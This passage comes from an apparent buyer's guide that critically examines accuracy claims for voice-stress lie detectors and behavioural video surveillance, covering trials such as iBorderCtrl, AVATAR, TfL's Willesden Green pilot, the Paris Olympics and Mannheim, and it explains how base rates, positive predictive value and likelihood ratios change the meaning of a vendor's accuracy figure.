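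The system also has a third verdict, "inconclusive", which 4 smugglers and 22 others received. The table counts these people as cleared, a choice Brown and colleagues made after seeing that most inconclusive verdicts fell on innocent people. If officers also searched everyone with an inconclusive result, they would stop 24 of 26 smugglers and 48 of 51 others, and the system's accuracy would drop to 35%. If a seller left out the inconclusive cases, sensitivity would be 20 of 22 (91%) and the false-positive rate would be 26 of 29 (90%), but the seller could advertise only the sensitivity. A buyer should therefore ask what share of people got no clear verdict and what happens to them in practice.

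The most impressive figure in the table comes from the equation. Vericator calculates nine basic measurements from a voice and several more from those. Because the researchers knew who had smuggled, they could try every combination within each family of measurements and pick the one that best separated smugglers from everyone else. The nine basic measurements alone allow 511 combinations. For the scripted interviews, the best combination used eight of the nine. It flagged 13 people, 11 of whom were smugglers, so 85% of its alerts were correct.

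Fitting an equation with that much freedom will turn up something that separates 26 people from 51 others, even if the voice carries no trace of smuggling. The best equation for the free interviews used only four measurements and did worse, with 67% of its alerts right, which is a sign of this problem. Brown and colleagues warn that the method favours good results and that they had no new people to test the equations on. As a rough check, they could have applied the scripted equation to the people the inspector had questioned freely, but they do not report trying it. Until somebody tests the equation on other people, 85% describes only how well it fits the 77 people it was fitted to.

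The inspector is the fairest comparison for the software because he did the job it was meant to assist. He caught half of the smugglers and cleared 67% of the others. He expected to do better when he could press people, but his results hardly changed: he caught 55% and cleared 65%. Across both interview styles, he flagged 31 of 59 smugglers and 38 of 111 others. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but he was only about one and a half times as likely to flag a smuggler as anyone else. The offline mode had the same ratio in the scripted interviews. The researchers also looked briefly for a way to combine his judgement with Vericator's and found no obvious improvement. This is relevant to the common sales argument that a weak score is harmless because it merely supports an officer.

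The results for one inspector in one lobby are a poor guide to inspectors in general, but they show why claiming to match or beat human judgement can be a modest claim.

### The argument that volunteers have too little to lose

Elkins, Burgoon and Nunamaker (2012), in *Vocal Analysis Software for Security Screening*, later tested a newer commercial program built on Vericator's method. Volunteers lied, committed a mock crime or went through stressful tasks, and the researchers ran their voices through the program. Its own verdicts on lying were no better than chance. Like Brown and colleagues, the researchers then fitted an equation to the underlying measurements. The equation's accuracy at predicting deception ranged from 46% to 62% across the analysis, far below Vericator's 85%. Measurements that the maker linked to stress, mental effort and fear did differ between truthful, deceptive and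 stressed speech, so Elkins and colleagues thought they were worth pursuing.

According to Elkins and colleagues, the sellers reply that their programs work only in the real world, where tension and consequences are high. This is a reasonable objection to laboratory studies. Brown and colleagues had tried to address it with armed guards, a cash bonus and the threat of interrogation, and their volunteers reported moderate to high involvement, but nobody risked prison. However, sellers who dismiss unfavourable results from volunteers cannot then rely on favourable ones, so they would have to remove every percentage from a mock study from their marketing.

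*The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) describes two tests from outside the laboratory. In a 2007 evaluation in a jail, where people had their own reasons to lie, voice stress analysis identified only 15% of deceptive subjects on average. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions tested a product that Eriksson and Lacerda had examined, and after spending three years and £2.4 million on it, concluded that it was not useful.

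### FAST and volunteers who act suspiciously

The Department of Homeland Security announced in 2008 that FAST was 78% accurate at detecting "mal-intent", its term for intent to do harm, and 80% accurate at detecting deception. Solomon's *Uncle Sam's 'Mal-intent'* describes the test behind these figures. In Maryland, 140 paid volunteers walked through two trailers full of sensors. Each had one of three roles: no harmful intent, harmful intent without a device, or harmful intent with a "disruptive device" to smuggle past them.

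Nobody in the trailers intended any harm, so the ground truth was the role on each volunteer's instruction sheet. According to a news report of the time, *'Pre-crime' detector*, the testers also told some volunteers to act shifty and to be evasive, deceptive and hostile. A system that flags these volunteers has found people who are good at following instructions to look suspicious, whereas a real attacker is told not to.

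The share of threats matters here too. If the three roles were equally common, two-thirds of the volunteers had harmful intent, and a machine that flagged everyone would have been 67% accurate. An accuracy of 78% is a much smaller improvement on that than on the 50% the same machine would have scored if only half the volunteers had harmful intent. The department's spokesman did not give the split or the false-positive rate.

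The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, obtained and published a fact sheet from the same department (EPIC, 2011). It puts FAST's accuracy at "up to 81 percent" in laboratory tests and mentions more than 800 participants across the programme. "Up to" means that 81% was the best of several results. That result also came from sensors that touch the body, whereas FAST was meant to measure travellers from a distance as they walked past. The fact sheet lists better signals from the contactless sensors among the remaining tasks.

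By May 2011 the department was claiming around 70% accuracy in laboratory tests and had just completed a first field test at a large venue in the north-eastern United States, Weinberger reported in *Terrorist 'Pre-crime' Detector Field Tested in U.S*. According to planning slides that EPIC obtained, the researchers wanted to recruit 100 to 200 people with experience in food service or security, pay them to work at a one-day VIP event and assign some of them to the "malintent" condition. Participants' intentions would therefore still be assigned, even at a real venue. Tom Ormerod, a psychologist at Lancaster University, told Weinberger that he welcomed the attempt to gather evidence before setting policy, but doubted that role-players resemble terrorists.

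The field test results would have helped to settle the matter. At the time, the department's spokesman told Weinberger that staff were still analysing them, and according to EPIC, the department later refused to make them public. When EPIC asked for records of later field testing, the Department of Homeland Security (2015) found 111 pages and withheld 50 of them in full. Outsiders cannot check the 78%, 80%, 81% or 70% figures, and a buyer should treat such figures as a developer's progress report.

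### iBorderCtrl and the people the model already knew

iBorderCtrl, the European Union's border trial, offers the clearest example of what happens when a model meets new people. O’Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, describe its lie detector. A picture of a uniformed border guard asks questions, a camera films the traveller's face, and neural networks turn the video into 38 measurements, such as a blink of the left eye or a turn of the head. A final network decides whether the combination looks truthful or deceptive. The detector does not analyse the voice, but its test has the same weaknesses as the tests of voice systems.

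The developers trained it on volunteers who packed a suitcase and answered 13 questions. The liars had invented identities and a forbidden item in the case, such as soap powder in a clear packet to represent drugs. All 86,586 entries in the resulting data set came from 32 people, 22 of them men and 22 of them white Europeans. Each person supplied about 2,700 nearly identical snippets, and extra snippets from one volunteer teach a model very little about the next.

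Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik reproduce the results of two tests the developers ran. In the first, the developers trained the model on part of each person's video and tested it on the rest. Accuracy was about 95% for both truthful and deceptive people. In the second, they left two people out of the training, one truthful and one lying, tested the model on those two, and repeated this nine times with other pairs. Accuracy fell to 75.6% for the truthful people and 73.7% for the liars. The drop of about 20 points shows how much the model had gained from training on the faces of the people it was tested on. Speech-emotion researchers found the same kind of drop when they stopped using the same actors in training and test recordings.

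Even within the lower figure, accuracy varied widely from person to person. The model was right every time for three of the nine truthful people and five of the nine liars, but only 10% of the time for one liar. If we count the model as correct about a person when it was right more than half of the time, it was correct about 13 of the 18 people. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 90%.

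Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik argue that the model very probably overfitted, meaning that it learned quirks of its training examples that do not hold for other people. It had 38 measurements to combine and only 30 people to learn from in each round. O'Shea and colleagues see the ability to combine many measurements as a strength. They accept the psychologists' finding that no single gesture reveals a lie, and they let the network find combinations that do, without a theory of why. That is a sound answer to the criticism that averted eyes prove nothing, but a network without a theory depends entirely on its examples and needs far more than 32 people.

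The cut-offs and the omitted cases also affect these percentages. The network gives each stretch of video a value between −1 and +1. The developers chose the cut-offs by experiment and labelled values near the middle "unclassifiable", but a border guard cannot set aside a traveller in the same way.

The test interviews also differed from the intended product. In the experiment the guard was a still picture with a synthetic voice, but the final version was meant to move and to change its manner according to how deceptive the traveller seemed. *Deception Detection Using Multimodal Machine Learning* (2025) describes a theory that liars watch how their listener reacts and adjust their behaviour. If that is right, people will lie differently to a guard that reacts, and the developers would have to measure the accuracy again.

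The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) describes a journalist's test of the system before she crossed from Serbia into Hungary. She answered all 16 questions honestly, but the system judged four answers false and gave her 48 points out of 100. A Hungarian policeman said that score meant further checks, though nobody carried them out. One traveller is only an anecdote, but the result is consistent with the developers' own figures. If the model is wrong about truthful people 24% of the time, an honest person can expect about four wrong verdicts in 16.

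A spokesperson for iBorderCtrl declined to answer The Intercept's questions. The European Commission (2020), answering a *Parliamentary question*, described the project as completed research in which deception detection was one of several components. This is a fair defence of running the trial, but it doesn't support the accuracy figures. Biometric Update's *Travelers to EU may be subjected to AI lie detector* reported that a court kept many details of the project closed for commercial reasons. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the scientists hoped to reach 85% accuracy. Of the three figures given for the product, 75% was measured on people who were not in the model's training data, 85% was this hope, and 95% was measured on people who were in the training data. A buyer who saw all three might mistake them for a range.

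### AVATAR and a field test without ground truth

The claimed accuracy of the Arizona kiosk AVATAR is lower, at 60 to 70% according to The Intercept. In an article by the security news site iHLS, the kiosk's co-developer Aaron Elkins put it at 60 to 75%, and sometimes up to 80%, compared with 54 to 60% for human judges. The bottom of his range for the kiosk is therefore no higher than the top of his range for people.

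Part of the evidence comes from an airport in Ottawa, where 82 volunteers went through a mock customs interview and half of them carried pretend drugs. The kiosk asked 17 questions while the corners of its screen showed icons for guns, other weapons, explosives and drugs. Eye tracking worked best, according to San Diego State University, because the pretend smugglers avoided looking at the drug icon. The volunteers had been thinking about a drug package throughout the experiment. A traveller carrying cash or forged papers would have had no icon to avoid. Elkins stressed that the best method changes with the situation, which is a good reason to distrust a single accuracy figure for the kiosk.

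*Field Tests of an AVATAR Interviewing System for Trusted Traveler Applicants*, by Nunamaker, Golob and colleagues, also reports on 258 interviews with real applicants in Nogales, in two rounds in 2011 and 2012. The system was supposed to show a warning colour only for a very large change from the speaker's usual voice, so that general nervousness would not count against anyone. It flagged 34% of answers in the first round and 39% in the second. In one interview it flagged 16 of 21 answers.

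These are strange results for a detector of rare anomalies. The second round had about 13 answers per applicant. If the kiosk had assigned colours at random, roughly one applicant in 500 would have finished with every answer green. The applicants had also passed a check against criminal, customs and terrorist databases before the interview, and officers rejected few of them afterwards, so most of the answers that the kiosk flagged were probably true. How many were true is unknown because the researchers did not check which answers were false. They say they were testing whether the kiosk could work in an office and left the accuracy of the flags to later studies.

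In the study, flags were about equally common for US and Mexican citizens, and for interviews in English and Spanish. This is useful to know because a large gap would have been alarming. But it doesn't show that the flags were accurate, since a machine that flagged answers at random would also flag these groups about equally often.

The notes from Nogales also record that some officers did not know the tablet with the results existed, and that one thought "voice quality" measured how well the microphone had picked up the answer. The speech recognition sometimes registered "yes" as "no". A sceptical buyer will ask whether an accuracy figure covers the whole chain, including the officer and the microphone, or only the model working from a clean recording. When Elkins called AVATAR "fully ready for implementation" in 2018, he pointed out that it had been in laboratories, airports and border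 stations. Its presence in those places does not show that its scores were accurate there.

### Percentages without a published test

Commercial vendors claim the highest accuracy. AC Global Risk, a California start-up, offered automated telephone interviews with yes-or-no questions and sorted people into four levels of risk. Its chief executive, Alex Martin, put the system's accuracy above 97%. The company published no white papers to support this and did not respond to The Intercept's repeated requests for comment or its list of questions, including one about what the software measures in a voice.

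The seven questions show that a buyer can learn little from the 97% figure. A tester can't look up a person's "risk" afterwards, so the company would first have to say what counts as a correct answer. The middle two of the four levels are "average" and "potential". If the figure counts only people in the lowest and highest levels, it leaves out everyone whose result was uncertain, just as a seller of Vericator could have left out the inconclusive cases.

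Björn Schuller, a professor at the University of Augsburg who has led research contests on emotion in the voice, told The Intercept that nobody can currently detect lying from the voice with more than 70% accuracy. Schuller co-founded a voice-analysis company, so he is a competitor as well as an expert. But O'Shea and colleagues, who had no voice product, describe a similar result from a 2016 research contest, where techniques for telling lies from truth in recordings from the University of Arizona reached about 67% accuracy.

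The measure used in that contest is worth copying. Because 76% of the test recordings were truthful, a program that called everything true would have had 76% overall accuracy. The organisers instead averaged the share of lies a program caught and the share of truths it cleared, so calling everything true scores 50%, the same as guessing. On this measure, with scripted questions, Vericator's live verdicts scored 46%, the inspector's 58% and the offline mode's 63%. The fitted equation scored 69%, but on the same people used to fit it.

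Clearspeed claims an accuracy above 95% on its 715 Afghan recruits, a far larger sample than Vericator's or iBorderCtrl's. The larger sample helps only if someone established the truth about each recruit without relying on the software. An investigation may have done that for recruits flagged as elevated risk. Among those who passed, a hostile recruit would count as a correct result until he acted, and perhaps even afterwards.

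A low share of threats could explain the whole accuracy figure. If 35 or fewer of the 715 recruits were hostile, a system that rated every recruit "minimal risk" would also have been more than 95% accurate. Clearspeed could answer this objection by publishing how many recruits it flagged, how many of those an independent check confirmed, and how the military looked for hostile recruits among those Clearspeed passed.

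Behavioral Signals, another voice-analysis company, quotes 85% accuracy for its software. Speech-emotion research often treats the labels that human listeners gave a recording as the correct answers. If the 85% was calculated this way, it measures how often the software agrees with people judging a tone of voice. That may be useful in a call centre, but at a checkpoint the software could mistake fear for hostility just as a listener would.

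If 85% is instead a figure for threats, its value depends on the number of hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes, and on how many people the company left out, all of which a buyer can request in a short email. In a test of 200 people that includes 100 threats, software that catches 85 of them and raises 15 false alarms is 85% accurate, and an alert multiplies the odds that a person is a threat by between five and six. If the 200 people include only 30 threats, software that never raises an alert, and so misses all 30, is also 85% accurate.

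## Test a claim about posture and movement in video

A video system's claims about movement are easier to check than a voice analyser's claims about lying, as long as a camera can film the movement and somebody counts the results. If the software reports a punch, a second person can replay the clip and decide whether there was one.

Most systems detect people, estimate their poses, track them and classify a few seconds of movement, as the violence demonstrator described earlier does. Many then add context, such as a place, a length of time or an object like a visible weapon, and this context often decides the outcome. Transport for London (TfL) tried such software at Willesden Green Underground station, where it raised an alert if a passenger stood still for 30 seconds on one side of a yellow line but not on the other.

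A mistake at one step carries over to the next. The official French evaluation, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025), describes many such mistakes that transport operators met in 2024. A camera picture is flat, so the head and chest of someone waiting on a platform can appear to be on the track. If a traveller's clothes match the floor, the software may overlook her and report her suitcase as abandoned. People in a dense crowd hide one another. The software could not tell individuals apart, so when an owner walked off and a stranger stopped beside the bag, it treated the bag as attended. An overall percentage does not show which step failed, so a buyer should ask for the errors at each one.

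### An act under way and an act that has not begun

A camera can film a fight or a fall, but a label such as "about to attack" is a prediction. The French trial avoided predictions almost entirely. Its eight kinds of event, which did not include fighting, were entering a forbidden area, moving in the wrong direction, dense crowds, sudden crowd movements, abandoned objects, firearms, fires and people on the ground after a fall.

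Some of the rules in London were predictions, although they appeared only to describe behaviour. TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review* lists an alert for anyone who sat on a bench for more than ten minutes. TfL set the time limits for some of these alerts to match behaviour seen before suicide attempts on its network. The bench rule produced 1,953 alerts. The software may have detected sitting correctly nearly every time, but the review does not report how many of these people were in danger. The rule can still be worth having because the response is an announcement or a visit from staff, but an alert would be a poor reason to send armed police.

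Predictions are also harder to check. When an officer approaches someone after an alert and no attack follows, the recording doesn't show whether the officer prevented one or there was never going to be one.

TfL wanted to detect aggression but could not with the training data it had. It switched to detecting raised arms, which it described as common in acts of aggression. Staff could also raise their arms on purpose to call for help. The detector produced 66 alerts in a year in which the station reported no violence against staff. Some may have been rehearsals, because TfL's totals include staged tests, and the rest could have been people waving or stretching. The review still lists them as "Arms raised, acts of aggression", and someone who reads only that line could mistake them for 66 aggressive incidents.

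### What the software learned from

Attacks rarely happen in front of the right camera, so developers stage them. In 2020, police in Mannheim filmed 136 scripted scenes, according to *Projekt „Intelligente Videoüberwachung“ in Mannheim kurz vor dem Abschluss* (2023), a government reply in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg. By August 2026 they had made 2,000 films and were planning 10,000, according to *10.000 Filme für ein Hallelujah* (2026), a commentary on the German news site netzpolitik. Officers act out the fights themselves, according to the headline of Stuttgarter Zeitung's *In Mannheim prügeln sich Polizisten nach Drehbuch* (2026). In London, a police firearms officer posed with a handgun and a machete in a closed station.

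Staged clips are useful because everyone knows what happened in each one. But an officer acting a punch wants it to look like a punch, while a real one may be half hidden behind someone's back. Models trained on actors' voices do worse on ordinary speakers, and a buyer should expect the same risk from models trained on acted fights until a test rules it out.

Staged films also leave out the hours in which nothing happens. Suppose a model wrongly flags 1% of harmless clips. In a test with 200 harmless clips, it makes only two mistakes. But a system that classifies the picture once a second makes 3,600 decisions an hour, so at the same rate it would raise 36 false alarms per camera in a quiet hour. Sellers should therefore test on uninterrupted footage and report false alarms per camera per day.

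Accuracy also changes when the software moves to a new place. The Comité d'évaluation found that results on site generally differed from those of the laboratory tests before the contract was awarded. The same algorithm gave more false alarms when the camera was farther away. Operators had adjusted the software in fine weather and had to switch some cameras off temporarily when storms hit at the start of the Olympics. The software worked better in station corridors than in open spaces, and much worse at night. If somebody knocked a camera, it covered the wrong area until staff recalibrated it.

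A fair test uses cameras, places and weather that the developers have never worked with, just as a fair test of a lie detector uses people who were not in its training data.

### Armed people and tactical video

A threat label can still be wrong when the analysis includes a visible object such as a gun, because gun detectors mistake harmless objects for guns. Maligireddy, Parla and colleagues (2025) found in *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* that their first model mistook a mobile phone and an infrared thermometer for firearms. They propose combining the object's appearance with the posture of the person holding it, because someone aiming a gun stands differently from someone reading a book.

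Earlier systems checked posture after the gun detector had finished. A check at that point can cancel a false alarm, but it cannot find a gun the detector missed. Maligireddy and colleagues therefore want to feed the joint positions and the picture into the detector together.

Roboflow, an online platform for labelled pictures, supplied 9,000 of the 9,500 images in their data set. The other 500 include 150 from a database of firearms in films, 100 from surveillance cameras and 50 harmless pictures. The first model was trained on 400 images and tested on 100, before the Roboflow pictures were added. Its average precision, which combines how many guns a model finds with how many of its detections are right, was 0.41 out of 1. For small objects, such as a handgun at the far end of a station hall, it was 0.15. Fifty harmless pictures are far too few to estimate false alarms for a camera that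 films harmless people all day.

The French resort of Cannes tested gun detection on live cameras during its film festival in May 2024. Outstretched arms and people scratching their noses triggered false alerts, and the software missed some of the guns that police officers wore close to the body. The city and the supplier, Videtics, then chose lower cameras and improved the settings. At events later that year, the software detected soldiers' weapons and a toy gun, but it still mistook bag straps and pushchairs for weapons. Across all the events, only one alert sent officers to the scene, where they found a blunt katana that somebody had won at a funfair. The other French supplier, Wintics, had decided not to offer gun detection because it considered its own software not good enough.

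Maligireddy and colleagues cite a method by Abruzzo and colleagues that estimates an armed person's threat level from posture once a gun has been found. Posture may well distinguish a raised gun from a holstered one, but it is much less useful for deciding who is dangerous, because an officer aiming at an attacker and an attacker aiming at an officer stand in much the same way. An observer could tell them apart by uniforms, orders and what happened in the previous minute, but a skeleton of joint positions contains none of this information.

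Tactical and body-worn video makes every step harder. The training system by Nierula and colleagues recognises postures and gestures relevant to conflict with 82 to 88% accuracy, but under conditions a patrol cannot have. It uses two or more cameras at different angles, which its developers stress helps when one part of the body hides another. A body-worn camera has a single view that moves with the officer. The training system also takes its context from a script. In the developers' example, the script specifies that the virtual citizen is not a native speaker and that the earlier exchange was tense, and the system uses this to interpret what the trainee does. On a street, somebody would have to supply the context in real time.

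Neither this trainer nor Meng's "threat intensity" framework, which was built around one short clip, is an independent field test of intent scoring from tactical video. A seller should have to produce such a test. Until a seller does, a buyer has no basis for believing that the score works outside a demonstration.

### Willesden Green

TfL's trial ran from October 2022 to the end of September 2023 on the station's existing cameras, some 20 years old. Software watched for everything from litter to people on the track, and produced more than 44,000 alerts. These are the main ones:

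| Trigger | Alerts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fare evasion | over 26,000 | TfL did not alert station staff, for fear of violence |
| Unauthorised access | about 7,000 | TfL dropped one gate because train drivers kept setting it off |
| Over the yellow line for 30 seconds | 2,194 | Staff made many more announcements |
| On a bench for 10 minutes | 1,953 | Used as an early warning of distress |
| Unfolded bikes and e-scooters | 644 | Switched off |
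| Arms raised | 66 | Replaced aggression detection |
| Weapons | 6 | No real weapon reported |

TfL switched off the bike detector because it could not tell an unfolded folding bike from an ordinary one, or an e-scooter from a child's scooter. Even an accurate detector can report things that nobody needs to know. The litter detector found newspapers and paper cups so reliably that it annoyed the staff, and TfL switched it off too.

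Supervisors received about 55 alerts a day and could mark each one as valid and needing action, valid but needing none, or invalid. Those verdicts would have shown the share of alerts that were right, but the review doesn't give their totals. It does report that staff acknowledged 63% of alerts for crime and antisocial behaviour and 36% of those for safeguarding. Using the system was voluntary, and acknowledgements fell in the later months. Some supervisors responded hours or days late, so TfL set the software to acknowledge alerts automatically after an hour. A published response rate is a poor measure of how often staff responded if it can include automatic acknowledgements.

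Other operators should check for missed cases as TfL did. Its team watched hours of recordings, noted every fare dodger the software had missed, and used those cases to improve the model. Detections then rose sharply. The same method would have shown how many acts of aggression or falls the software missed, although a quiet station has few of either. The software also flagged parents who went through the gates with their children as fare dodgers, until TfL excluded people shorter than the gate.

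By January 2025 TfL was looking for places to hold similar trials later that year, according to ActonW3's *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms*.

### The 2024 Olympics

A French law of May 2023 allowed software to analyse camera pictures at large events until March 2025. Four operators took part: the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport company RATP and the city of Cannes. Their results depend heavily on what counts as a correct alert. The last column of the table counts alerts that RATP passed to its security control room, that SNCF considered relevant, or that led the Paris police command room to act.

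| Operator and event | Alerts | Technically correct | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, forbidden areas | 1,546 | 1,222 (79%) | 11 |
| RATP, dense crowds | 346 | 305 (88%) | 1 |
| RATP, abandoned objects | 193 | 42 (22%) | 2 |
| SNCF, abandoned objects | 270 | 102 (38%) | 21 |
| Paris police, all events (Paralympics) | 431 | 386 (90%) | 55 |

RATP's software was technically right in 75% of its 2,085 alerts, but only 14 alerts, about one in 150, went to the control room. A maintenance worker on the track counts as a correct detection even though he is supposed to be there. Of SNCF's 102 correctly detected objects, 81 were cleaning equipment. The software also flagged puddles, benches and, more seriously, people sitting still, including homeless people.

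The operators reasonably attributed the low numbers to the many police officers and security staff present during the Games, who usually saw a problem before the software did. The software was more useful where nobody stood guard, for example on an uninhabited island near the rowing venue at Vaires-sur-Marne. RATP halved its response time after an alert. But the Comité d'évaluation judged the number of interventions extremely low for the money and equipment involved. SNCF counted three during the Olympics and one during the Paralympics, and the Paris police counted one.

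Cannes had the worst start, with 37,194 alarms from 17 cameras during the 13-day festival, almost two a minute for the single officer on duty. Operators dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go and look. The city later raised the alarm threshold, which made the workload manageable but risked more missed events. Other operators had set theirs so high that they received too few alerts to evaluate. RATP received no alerts for sudden crowd movements during the Olympics and only one before them, at a Taylor Swift concert.

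Fire and fall detection did badly throughout. Fire detection reacted to car headlights, flashing police lights and fountains at sunset. The Paris police dropped fall detection during set-up because the software confused a person on the ground with any object of a similar size, and in Cannes it mistook the pavement for a fallen person. These failures matter for threat scoring because a fall is easier to recognise than an intention.

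The committee had repeatedly asked for spot checks for missed incidents and wanted staff to stage incidents in real conditions, but only some operators checked, and only occasionally. The 75% and 90% figures are therefore positive predictive values, and a buyer cannot calculate sensitivity from them.

The committee called the software's practical value limited but real. Members of parliament drew different conclusions from the same results. The Sénat, the upper house, considered them too patchy to justify either keeping or abandoning the system, and saw reasons to prolong the trial. Dumortier (2026) notes in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO* that both the committee and parliament found the software had not contributed significantly to security at the Games. The experiment is nevertheless returning, and a report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, discusses the software's use at the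 2030 Winter Games.

### Mannheim and Hamburg

The German projects come closer to threat scoring, because their software looks for violence. Mannheim's project began in December 2018. Six months later, a citizen asked how often the algorithm had spotted suspicious behaviour and how many incidents it had missed. Polizeipräsidium Mannheim (2019), the city's police headquarters, replied that the software was not yet producing any alerts. By the end of 2023 it was producing them, but the developers used them only to improve the system, and nobody logged them in a standard way. The state's interior ministry called the results very reliable and robust, but in the same reply could not say how many alerts had been right.

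That reply also includes figures unrelated to the software. In the first ten months of 2023, people watching ordinary video screens noticed 552 incidents relevant to the police in Mannheim, and officers responded at once to 334 of them.

By February 2025, 40 cameras were connected to the software, according to Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Stand der Umsetzung des intelligenten Videoschutzes* (2025). Police were running it alongside the human observers on a "black monitor", a screen that stays dark until the software detects something. Comparing the observers' list of incidents with the software's detections would show what share of those incidents the software also detected. This would not be an exact sensitivity, because the observers miss incidents too, but it would be far more informative than the qualitative descriptions published so far. After visiting the site in its seventh year,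 Schwarzbeck (2025) concluded in *Hier wird die Überwachung getestet, die so viele Städte wollen* that the technology worked poorly.

Hamburg adopted the Mannheim software in July 2023 to test whether it would work elsewhere without further training. Police tested it for three months with four cameras on Hansaplatz, a square near the main station. It looked for hitting, kicking, pushing and groups of onlookers, according to Euro Security's *Polizeiarbeit der Zukunft Erprobung intelligenter Videobeobachtung auf dem Hansaplatz gestartet*. The software found eleven incidents relevant to the police, and a spokesperson for the city's interior ministry considered its added value proven, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Police want to expand intelligent video surveillance*.

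Judging the system's accuracy requires the total number of alerts as well as the eleven hits. If it raised 22 alerts in those three months, half of them were right, and if it raised 1,100, one in a hundred was. The number of fights it missed is also needed. According to Berlinboxx's *KI-gestützte Videoüberwachung in Berlin*, a speaker for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told a committee of Berlin's parliament that both pilots, not only Mannheim's, had trouble with hugs, but that claim also comes without a count.

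Meanwhile, the technology is spreading. Hamburg planned a second trial until September 2026. In November 2026, the city's underground operator was testing behaviour recognition in stations and intended to add the busy Landungsbrücken stop early in 2027, although hardly any reliable figures exist, according to *Jetzt noch mehr Verhaltensscanner-Kameras* (2026). Berlin has budgeted about €1.9 million to equip one square, Kottbusser Tor, where the trial had not begun by September (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *KI-Videoüberwachung an kriminalitätsbelasteten Orten (kbO) und an Liegenschaften*, 2026). Face recognition is planned for Mannheim's cameras as part of a pilot that the state's new governing coalition agreed in May 2026, which will also cover two more cities (Schwarzbeck, *Kameras sollen prüfen, wer und wie brav du bist*, 2026). The state had promised a scientific evaluation of the Mannheim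 project for early 2027.

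## Convert the accuracy figure to a rare event

Even if a seller has answered every question so far and the test was fair, the buyer still has to work out what the sensitivity and false-positive rate mean at a checkpoint, where threats are far rarer than in a test.

TruthAI, an automated security interview on a phone, shows how much difference this conversion makes. The Israeli company Suspect Detection Systems presented it in October 2026, after an attempted attack aboard a Flydubai flight to Israel raised the question of how to spot a threat among the crew. *אחרי תקרית פליי דובאי* ("After the Flydubai incident"; Kahan, 2026), the original report on the Israeli news site ynet, says that crew members tap their answers on the touchscreen, an algorithm analyses their "psychophysiological and cognitive" reactions and compares them with a database, and the result is either "suspect" or "not suspect".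 Because TruthAI scores touchscreen answers, its figures are no evidence about voice or gait scoring. But the same arithmetic applies to any threat score, and TruthAI's figures are better than those from any independent test of a voice product.

The Yeshiva World's *COCKPIT SECURITY* (2026) reports that TruthAI has a false-positive rate of about 4% and misses about 10% of people with malicious intentions (a sensitivity of about 90%). A Russian-language article, NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ-система выявляет подозрительных членов экипажей самолетов по данным "детектора лжи"* (2026), mistakenly reverses the two rates, with 4% wrongly cleared and 10% wrongly suspected. A buyer who relied on that version would expect two and a half times as many false alerts. Neither article reports who measured the rates, how many people were tested, or how the testers determined who had malicious intentions. The calculations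 below take the 90% and 4% figures at face value, which is generous to the product.

### From whole people to a formula

If 10,000 people take the phone interview and 34% of them are threats, there are 3,400 threats and 6,600 harmless people. The 34% is the share of smugglers in the scripted half of the mock checkpoint test of Vericator. The software flags 90% of the threats, which is 3,060 hits, and 4% of the harmless people, which is 264 false alerts. So 3,060 of the 3,324 alerts, or 92%, are correct.

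Now a million people take the same interview and 10 of them are threats, a base rate of 1 in 100,000. The software flags 9 of the 10. It also flags 4% of the 999,990 harmless people, which is about 40,000. Only about one alert in 4,400 (0.02%) is correct, even though the software flags threats and harmless people at the same rates as before.

To write this in symbols, let N be the number of people screened, b the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. There are N × b threats, so the number of hits is N × b × s. There are N × (1 − b) harmless people, so the number of false alerts is N × (1 − b) × f. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the hits divided by all alerts, and N cancels out:

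PPV = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Because N cancels, an alert is equally unreliable at a small airline and a large one with the same base rate, though the large one has more alerts. The table applies the formula to a million people at four base rates. The rates of 1 in 750 and 1 in 10,000 are estimates from the largest field study of checkpoint screening.

| Base rate | Threats | Hits | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
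|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 340,000 | 306,000 | 26,400 | 92% |
| 1 in 750 | 1,333 | 1,200 | 39,947 | 2.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 39,996 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9 | 40,000 | 0.02% |

In the lower three rows, the number of false alerts hardly changes because nearly everyone is harmless, while the number of hits falls towards zero. Overall accuracy does not reflect this decline, since it rises from 94% in the first row to 96% in the last.

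### Odds and the likelihood ratio

A shorter version of the formula can be done in the head. Odds compare the number of threats with the number of harmless people, so a base rate of 1 in 100,000 means odds of 1 to 99,999. Dividing the hits by the false alerts gives the odds that a flagged person is a threat:

odds after an alert = b / (1 − b) × s / f

The first part is the odds before the alert. The second, s / f, is the likelihood ratio. TruthAI's is 90 divided by 4, or 22.5, so an alert multiplies the odds by 22.5 whatever they were. Odds of 1 to 99,999 become 22.5 to 99,999, or about 1 to 4,444. When the threat is rare, odds and probability are almost identical, so a buyer can multiply the base rate by the likelihood ratio to get the approximate probability of a threat after an alert. When the threat is common, the buyer has to convert between odds and probability. Odds of 34 to 66 become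 about 11.6 to 1, which is the 92% probability given earlier.

The software passes 10% of threats and 96% of harmless people, so a pass multiplies the odds that someone is a threat by 10/96, roughly a tenth. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a person who passes has a risk of about 1 in 960,000, but the risk was already tiny before the interview.

Vericator's live verdicts had a likelihood ratio of 0.74. Across the two interview styles that Brown and colleagues tested, the software flagged 9 of 59 smugglers (15.3%) and 23 of 111 others (20.7%), and the ratio is the first rate divided by the second. Because it is below 1, an alert made it less likely that the person was smuggling. Of the people the software flagged, 28% were smugglers, compared with 36% of those it cleared. An officer who searched only flagged people would have found fewer smugglers per search than one who picked people at random.

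Being cleared by Vericator multiplied the odds by only 1.07, which is too little to justify searching the people it clears. The groups were also small enough that the true ratio for an alert could be between about 0.4 and 1.5, so the results don't show that an alert lowers the risk. At 1.5, an alert would raise a risk of 1 in 100,000 to 1.5 in 100,000.
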